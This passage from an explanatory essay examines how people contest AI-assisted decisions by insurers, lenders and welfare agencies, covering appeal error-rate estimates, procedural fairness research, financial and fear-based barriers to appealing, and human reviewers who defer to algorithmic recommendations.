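Suppose a health insurer uses AI to help assess requests for treatment and refuses 1,000 of them. 100 patients appeal and 80 win. The error rate is unknown, because nobody has checked the 900 refusals that patients accepted. It is not necessarily the 80% that critics may infer from the appeals, or the 8% that the insurer may cite because it reversed only 80 of the 1,000 refusals.

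The table gives two possibilities. In the first, patients appeal mainly when they have a strong case, and only 5% of unappealed refusals are wrong. In the second, who appeals depends on illness or lack of money, and unappealed refusals are wrong as often as appealed ones.

| | Refusals | Wrong if strong cases appeal | Wrong if appeals are unrelated to merit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient appealed | 100 | 80 | 80 |
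| Patient did not appeal | 900 | 45 | 720 |
| Total | 1,000 | 125 (12.5%) | 800 (80%) |

The insurer would publish the same appeal and reversal rates in both cases. The calculation also assumes that every appeal had the right outcome. But a patient may win because a doctor sent a missing document, and the refusal may have been reasonable without it. Another may lose because the reviewer repeated the original mistake.

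The insurer could learn more by having independent doctors review a random sample of the refusals that nobody appealed. If they examined 200 and found 30 wrong, the estimated error rate would be 15%, plus or minus about five points. That would mean about 135 wrong refusals among the 900 unappealed ones, and about 215 among all 1,000. Reviewers would need to see the full medical file, since a wrong refusal can look reasonable if the insurer's record is incomplete.

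To separate the AI's mistakes from the staff's, the insurer would also need to record what the AI recommended in each case. If staff had refused 200 treatments that the AI had recommended approving, the published reversal rate would include their mistakes as well as the AI's. The rate also omits treatments that the insurer wrongly approved, because patients don't appeal against approvals.

### Fairness and accuracy

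Being able to appeal may matter to people even when they lose. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) argues that to accept an AI system's authority, people need not only accuracy but also reasons they can follow, an accessible way to challenge decisions, impartial review and effective redress. Abiri draws on earlier procedural justice research, which found that people accept even unfavourable decisions more readily when authorities explain them in terms they can understand.

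Some evidence suggests that people care more about being able to appeal a decision than about having a human oversee it. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) cites a study in which contestability contributed to people's sense that a procedure was fair, while human oversight had no detectable effect. This may be because an appeal lets people give their side, while a supervisor they never meet may seem no different from the software.

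Perceived fairness is a poor measure of whether an appeal system works. A polite letter and a hearing could make people feel better treated even if the reviewer rejected every appeal. An agency could also correct most of its errors through random checks and still seem unfair to people who never got to present their case. An evaluation needs to measure both how people feel about the procedure and how many wrong decisions it changes.

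Abiri also recommends remedies that correct the rule as well as the individual outcome. For the applicant with the misread payslip, the lender would make a new decision on her loan. It would also repair the payslip reader and reopen other cases it had affected, including those of people who had never complained.

### Barriers that remain after an explanation

For *Two Means to an End Goal*, Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 experts on AI regulation and design about contesting public bodies' decisions. The experts sorted 40 cards that described ways to explain or contest a decision. They also discussed an algorithm that a French welfare agency uses to detect fraud, first from the perspective of a claimant it had flagged and then from the agency's.

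The experts distinguished court cases from cheaper channels such as mediators and ombudspersons, and individual complaints from collective ones, in which many people challenge a pattern of decisions together. They thought neither explanation nor contestation would help much when the system exists to punish people, when it disproportionately targets vulnerable groups, or when people can't find or use a channel outside the courts.

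The interviews are evidence about how specialists understand the problem. The researchers recruited the specialists partly through their own networks and did not interview any claimants, who might have named other obstacles. Still, the specialists' concerns help distinguish barriers that information can remove from those that need other remedies.

| Barrier | What an explanation could do | What else the person may need |
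|---|---|---|
| Not knowing that software played a part | Remove it by saying so | Nothing |
| Not knowing which facts the system used | Remove it by listing them | A way to correct the file |
| Not knowing what rule applied | Remove it by stating and justifying the rule | A way to challenge the rule itself |
| Lack of time | Shorten the preparation | A longer deadline, or payments that continue during the appeal |
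| Cost | Reduce it slightly | Free advice or representation |
| Fear of the agency | Little | Protection from retaliation, or a collective complaint |
| A reviewer who defers to the system | Little | A reviewer who examines the case independently |

A small calculation shows why information may not be enough. In purely financial terms, an appeal is worthwhile when

*p* × *V* > *c*,

where *p* is the chance of winning, *V* is the value of winning and *c* is the cost of appealing. Suppose a claimant could recover a payment of 300, has a 40% chance of winning, and would lose 200 in wages and travel. The appeal is worth 120 on average, so it doesn't pay. An explanation that helps her write a better objection might raise the chance of winning to 60%, but the appeal would still be worth only 180. A free adviser who reduced her costs to 50 would make it worthwhile even at the original 40%.

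Fear can cancel that benefit. If the claimant thinks complaining has a 5% chance of leading to a wider investigation that would cost her 4,000, her expected cost of appealing rises by 200. An explanation might even increase this fear by revealing how much the agency knows about her. A collective complaint would spread the cost and make it harder to single her out, though the experts thought the EU had not yet explored this option enough.

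Agencies have reasons to discourage appeals. One expert told Schmude and colleagues that institutions with a proper procedure would be "submerged by requests and contestation". The experts suggested involving affected people in a system's design so that fewer would object to its basic rules. That could reduce complaints about the policy, but it would not prevent errors in individual cases, such as misread payslips.

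For a person contesting an AI output, the hardest barrier to see is a reviewer who defers to the system. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which human monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations. Such a reviewer would be least helpful to the people with the strongest cases.

Deference can also come from incentives. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive a recommendation. In marginal cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40%. The results are consistent with recommendations changing the repercussions a judge faces for a decision. For example, a judge may find it safer to release someone if she can later point to a recommendation.

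Elections can have a similar effect. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges seeking re-election followed recommendations to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before the vote. After the vote, they returned to their usual behavior, and misconduct rates hardly changed. A defendant with a good argument for release might therefore be detained in the weeks before an election but released later, with the same explanation each time.

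An appeal body can reduce this kind of deference by having the reviewer read the file and record a provisional decision before seeing the AI's recommendation, much as the German radiologists read each mammogram before any alert appeared. It can also test reviewers by mixing past cases with known errors into the appeals. If a reviewer upholds most of those wrong decisions, giving applicants better explanations will not get their decisions corrected.
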